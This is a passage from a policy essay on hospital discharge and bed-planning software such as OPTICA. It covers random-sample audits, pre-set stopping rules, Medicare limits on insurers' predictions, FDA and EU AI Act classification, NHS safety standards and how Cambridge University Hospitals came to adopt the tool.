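Families can report problems at home that a hospital would miss if it looked only at its own records of prompt discharges. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the government told hospitals in England to discharge patients as soon as it was clinically safe, normally within about three hours of the decision. Healthwatch England and the British Red Cross then collected the experiences of 590 patients, carers and staff for *590 people's stories of leaving hospital during COVID-19* (2020). Of those who answered the survey, 82% had no follow-up visit or assessment at home, and almost one in five of these people reported an unmet care need. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the figures can't be applied to all patients.

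Random sampling deals with that weakness. Each month, reviewers could pick 100 discharges at random, read the notes and telephone each patient and whoever looks after them. The reviewers should not know which discharges the software had suggested. *A report of investigations into unsafe discharge from hospital* (2016), by the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS in England, describes failures they could look for. Patients had left before they were clinically ready, or without a proper assessment or a plan for care at home. In some cases nobody had told the family.

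A hundred reviews are too few to rule out rare harm. If 2% of discharges are unsafe, there is a 13% chance that a sample of 100 will contain none of them. Reviewers who find no unsafe discharges in 300 cases can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. Reviews are more useful for finding out why a discharge went wrong. For example, a review can show that a patient left without her heart tablets after the pharmacist went home at five, which a death record can't.

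Staff may know about a problem before any of these checks find it, as they did with the stopped clocks in New Zealand. But their warnings may not reach senior managers, as naviHealth's response to its own staff's complaints suggests. Reports should therefore go to someone outside the management line responsible for beds, and the hospital should publish what it did in response.

### Deciding beforehand when to stop

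Once a hospital has announced savings, its managers will want to believe the innocent explanation for every warning sign. Before launch, they can guard against this by writing a stopping rule that specifies which outcomes to watch, what level triggers action, and who acts.

This invented rule is for a hospital that admits 3,000 patients a month. The hospital normally expects 240 of them to die within 30 days and 900 to die or return.

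| Trigger | Who can act | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| One patient goes home on the software's date without care she needed | Nurse in charge of the ward | The ward stops using the dates until a safety officer has reviewed the case |
| 270 or more deaths in a month | Medical director | All wards pause the software while doctors review the deaths |
| 950 or more returns and deaths in a month | Medical director | Reviewers examine a random sample within two weeks |
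| The supplier changes the model before the hospital has tested the new version | Clinical safety officer | The hospital uses the old version or none |

With a steady death rate of 8%, chance alone would produce a month with 270 or more deaths about once every three and a half years. If the software raised the rate to 8.5%, the count would reach 270 about one month in six, so the alarm would come after six months on average, by which time about 90 extra people would have died. The rule works much faster than the trial because it relies on the hospital already knowing its normal death rate and being able to tolerate an occasional false alarm.

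That assumption is generous, because a hard winter can change the death rate by more than half a percentage point. The hospital needs a separate expected number of deaths for each month, adjusted for how sick patients were on arrival. Even then, the alarm is only a reason to pause and investigate, because it does not prove that the software caused any deaths.

Pausing the software can also harm patients. If it saves 0.3 days per patient, a month without it uses 900 more bed days, or 30 beds every night. In January, that might leave 30 people in a corridor instead of on a ward. If a hospital sets its trigger levels too low, chance variation will repeatedly make it pause a useful tool, and each extra trigger adds false alarms. The hospital could let one person pause the software but require a committee, including a patient representative and a doctor from outside the project, to restart it.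 The manager who has to find free beds that day should not have the final say on either decision.

The hospital also has to be able to run without the software. Staff need a current list of patients and outstanding tasks that doesn't depend on it, and someone must know how to run the morning bed meeting from that list. If the software books transport automatically, a nurse has to check the existing bookings while it is paused. Wards can rehearse working without the software for a few weeks a year. If the hospital chooses those weeks at random, it can also compare care with and without the software.

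### Medicare and the insurer's forecast

Medicare limits how private insurers can use predictions. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, Medicare Advantage plans may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but they can't end payment on the basis of that prediction. They must assess her condition before issuing a notice that payment will end. A February 2024 memo from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, also covers decisions to admit patients to hospital. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals, reports that an algorithm does not comply if it determines coverage from "a larger data set" instead of the patient's own history, her doctor's recommendations or her clinical notes.

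These rules cover the grounds for a decision but not its timing, so an insurer could still use a 17-day forecast to schedule its reassessment for day 16.

CMS had proposed stronger guardrails for insurers' use of AI but declined to adopt them in its April 2025 rule, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The American Society of Hematology reports that CMS said it would continue to consider regulating AI. The rule did confirm that patients can appeal an adverse coverage decision no matter when the insurer makes it, and it required insurers to notify both patients and providers. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) describes its changes as updates to quality ratings and enrolment.

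On 20 November 2026 CMS proposed another overhaul, including changes to the quality ratings that would cut payments to insurers by more than $100 billion over a decade (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*). The proposal is not yet law, and lawsuits are likely. If it passes, insurers will have less money and more reason to shorten the care they pay for, so enforcing the rule on predictions will matter more.

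### Bed software in American and European law

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has little authority over software that only manages beds. Its *Step 2* quotes the statute, under which software for a health facility's administrative support is not a device. This includes software for admissions, business analytics and the use of past claims to predict future demand. The agency's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* lists software that manages or schedules hospital rooms or bed spaces.

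A tool that advises a doctor about a particular patient may count as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the guidance on clinical decision support that the FDA revised in January 2026. Such software can fall outside device law only if it meets several conditions, one of which is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves (Bass, Berry & Sims, 2026). A model that predicts Thursday's empty beds is probably administrative. If the supplier markets the same model as a way to tell which patients are safe to go home on Thursday, it may become a device, even if the code stays the same.

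The FDA must report every two years on the risks and benefits of the software that Congress excluded. In July 2026 it asked for evidence about patient safety, including how organisations oversee the software's recommendations and watch for overreliance on them. Hospitals with audit results could have submitted them, but the request did not require hospitals to carry out audits.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose and places most duties on those it considers high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act. As Orrick explains, it delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the 2027 date are exempt unless they are substantially modified, but those intended for public authorities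 must comply by August 2030.

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples of what counts as high-risk. Several concern patient flow.

| Use of AI | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Estimating healing time to manage hospital rooms and beds | Outside the emergency-care category |
| Putting emergency department patients in order of priority | High-risk |
| Sharing out limited home-care hours | High-risk |
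| Managing health-insurance claims | Outside the insurance category |

The European Commission reasons that checking whether an insurance policy covers a treatment differs from assessing risk or setting a price, even though the outcome may affect the patient. A private insurer's tool for deciding when to stop paying for rehabilitation would therefore probably fall outside this category, while a council's tool for allocating carers would not, although the two decisions can have much the same effect on a patient waiting to go home.

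A bed-planning tool can still be high-risk for other reasons. The amended Act excludes software used only for efficiency from the "safety components" of a product, unless its failure would endanger health. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) adds that if one module of a combined system has a high-risk use, the whole system is high-risk. Bundling bed forecasts with emergency triage would therefore bring both under duties on data, documentation and human oversight. Having a clinician check the output does not change the classification. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the final version could differ.

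### Safety duties in the NHS

England's clinical-safety standards apply to health IT systems generally, so they cover operational tools that American device law leaves out. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 covers manufacturers and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use their products. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* requires both to carry out a risk assessment, so a hospital can't rely entirely on the supplier's.

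Health bodies must currently "have regard to" these standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow stricter duties in future, including for IT suppliers. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a consultation on revising the standards.

Some hospitals do not meet even the current duty. Researchers quoted by the BMJ Group concluded that NHS organisations in England were "systematically failing to comply" with the digital safety standards. They acknowledged that their data lacked the detail interviews would have provided, and their survey did not cover GPs or adult social care.

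Compliance might not reveal a bad objective anyway, because safety assessments tend to concentrate on malfunctions, such as a list that shows the wrong patient. Software that finds the quickest way to empty a ward can be working correctly and still harm patients. The harm may appear only after months of use, and NHS England's focus groups identified both AI governance and monitoring after launch as weaknesses in the current standards. A hospital can address this itself by listing "the software meets its target and patients do worse" as a hazard, with the audit and the stopping rule as safeguards.

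### How Cambridge came to use OPTICA

*NHS Federated Data Platform*, published by Cambridge University Hospitals, a large NHS trust, gives an unusually frank account of how the trust adopted OPTICA. The trust says it did not formally appraise alternative discharge tools. NHS England required trusts to use the national platform and supplied OPTICA through it free of charge. The trust did not have to write its own business case and took no part in choosing Palantir as the platform's supplier.

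The trust did examine some of the risks. It prepared a patient safety case, which its chief clinical information officer approved, and a data-protection assessment. It also checked that OPTICA worked with its electronic records, and it had problems fixed before launch. After patients, staff and members of the public raised concerns, it gave patients more information.

When money is short, it is understandable not to pay for another product if a free one is available. But a free tool still takes up staff time, and the trust could have compared it with the existing way of tracking discharges without buying anything. The national requirement is also at most a partial explanation. The trust chose other companies' products over several of the platform's other applications because it judged those products more beneficial. And the regional health board was asked to approve OPTICA in September 2024,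 more than a year before NHS England published the planning framework that the trust now cites.

The trust relied partly on benefits that OPTICA had "already demonstrated" elsewhere, the claim that NHS England and the Health Foundation dispute. NHS England leaves trusts to write their own case studies. The trust and NHS England can therefore each cite the other for evidence that the tool works, though neither has compared it with an alternative.

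Responsibility for stopping the system is similarly divided. NHS England chose the supplier and set the requirement, while the trust controls the data and has the safety case. The trust says it will keep using OPTICA while the tool helps patients, unless regulators direct otherwise, and would review its use if national requirements or guidance changed. In its account, the trust names no outcome or level that would lead it to stop. NHS England can't see the trust's OPTICA data, so it may not learn of harm there unless the trust reports it.

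A written agreement could close this gap. NHS England could pay for the audit and confirm that a trust may pause the tool without breaching the national requirement. The trust could name the person who decides whether to pause it, and could send the audit results to NHS England, which could then warn other hospitals. In Cambridge, the regional board that oversees OPTICA already includes partners from outside the hospital, who are well placed to notice if patients start going home before their care is in place.
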